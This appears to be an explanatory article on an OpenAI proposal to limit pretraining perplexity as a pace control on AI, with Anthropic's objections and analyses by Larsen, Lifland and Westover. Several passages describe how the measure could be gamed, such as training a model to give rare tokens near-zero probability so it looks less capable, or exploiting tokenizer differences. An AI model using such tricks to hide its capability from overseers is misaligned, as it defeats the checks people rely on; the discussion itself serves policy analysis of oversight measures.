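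Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change is an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI acknowledges having little test data. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely.

A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a compute threshold. If better algorithms let a company train an equally good predictor of text with a sixth of the compute, the model's perplexity would not change, so the limit would still apply. It would also apply equally to small companies.

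Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That condition is hard to convert into a number. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

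### Anthropic's reply and other objections

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in response. He considers loss an excellent research tool and wants to work with OpenAI on shared measures. However, *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists three problems he sees with using loss as a limit: it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, companies can manipulate it, and limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

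The evidence for the first problem is strong. The table gives some of Kaplan's examples, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Log-perplexity after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was much more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although almost three years separate them. Over much the same period, the longest time horizon grew about 90-fold, but anyone who judged AI progress by perplexity alone would have thought it had almost stopped.

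*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, AI Futures Project, 2026) gives a simple example of how a company could manipulate a perplexity test. The company could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The first Z in the test text would then make the model's perplexity infinite, so the model would seem far below any limit on capability.

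Auditors would notice that, but a milder version would be harder to spot. If a model gives one token in every thousand a probability of 10^−30, its log-perplexity rises by about 0.07. That increase would hide about three years of progress at OpenAI's old rate, and the model could be just as useful for everything else.

Perplexity per token is hard to compare between companies even if nobody cheats. Davidmanheim (2026) says in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its models' perplexity per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of the probabilities add up to 120 for each model. If one company divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their models' log-perplexities are 0.92 and 0.67. The second figure is already beyond the range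 where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities.

Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. Kaplan also objects that each company tests its models on its own code, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily fix this by creating a shared test set. Leaving out reinforcement learning is a more serious problem, because no change to the test text can correct it.

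A limit could also lead to a sudden jump later, because companies could keep improving their algorithms without using them in a large training run. If algorithms improved sixfold during a one-year limit, a company could multiply its effective compute by six as soon as the limit ended, with no new chips. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also raised this problem. To prevent this jump, Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms. They still support a perplexity limit on its own, because even a temporary delay gives people time to prepare, and companies could correct the rules as problems appeared.

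Their argument is reasonable if the limit is a first step. It is weaker if existing pretrained models need only more reinforcement learning to automate AI research, which Larsen and colleagues consider plausible. In that case, a perplexity limit would slow pretraining when reinforcement learning is the part that needs slowing.

Kaplan wants companies to track several measures together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would make it harder for a company to look safe by manipulating a single number, but it would also make it harder to agree on a limit. Some of these measures are also much less precise than perplexity. METR, for example, put the plausible speed-up at Anthropic anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold.
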